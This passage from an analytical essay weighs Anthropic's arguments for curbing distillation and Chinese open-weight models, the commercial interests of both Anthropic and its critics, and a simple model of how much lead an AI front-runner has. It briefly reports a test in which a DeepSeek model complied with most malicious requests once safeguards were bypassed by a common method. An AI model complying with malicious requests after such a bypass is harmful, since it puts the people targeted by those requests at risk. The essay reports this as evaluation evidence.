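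Anthropic cites two pieces of evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. And in a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful. American companies compete with each other, and would still do so if China were two years behind.

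Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would weaken its competitors and make its own products easier to sell abroad. Cheap Chinese open-weight models have pushed American companies to lower their prices, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against distillation and Chinese open-weight models.

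That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims but not to dismiss them, and its critics have interests too. Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and would benefit if it could learn from their models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that favors open models, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models.

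A stronger reply is that closing the channels may make China more independent. The Economist suggested that American labs might regret cutting off their rivals, who would then have to reach the frontier on their own. Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the export controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. That is a reasonable answer about chips, but methods are different, because a company that can no longer distill has more reason to invest in its own research, as Chinese companies did after the 2007 export rule.

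In the original example, suppose restrictions cut f from 1 to 0.5 but spur the follower to raise g from 0.4 to 0.7. The lag would still be 5.6 months, which would hide the leader's loss of room to slow down. Before the restrictions, the leader could have halved its speed and stayed ahead, but now the follower would overtake it if it did.
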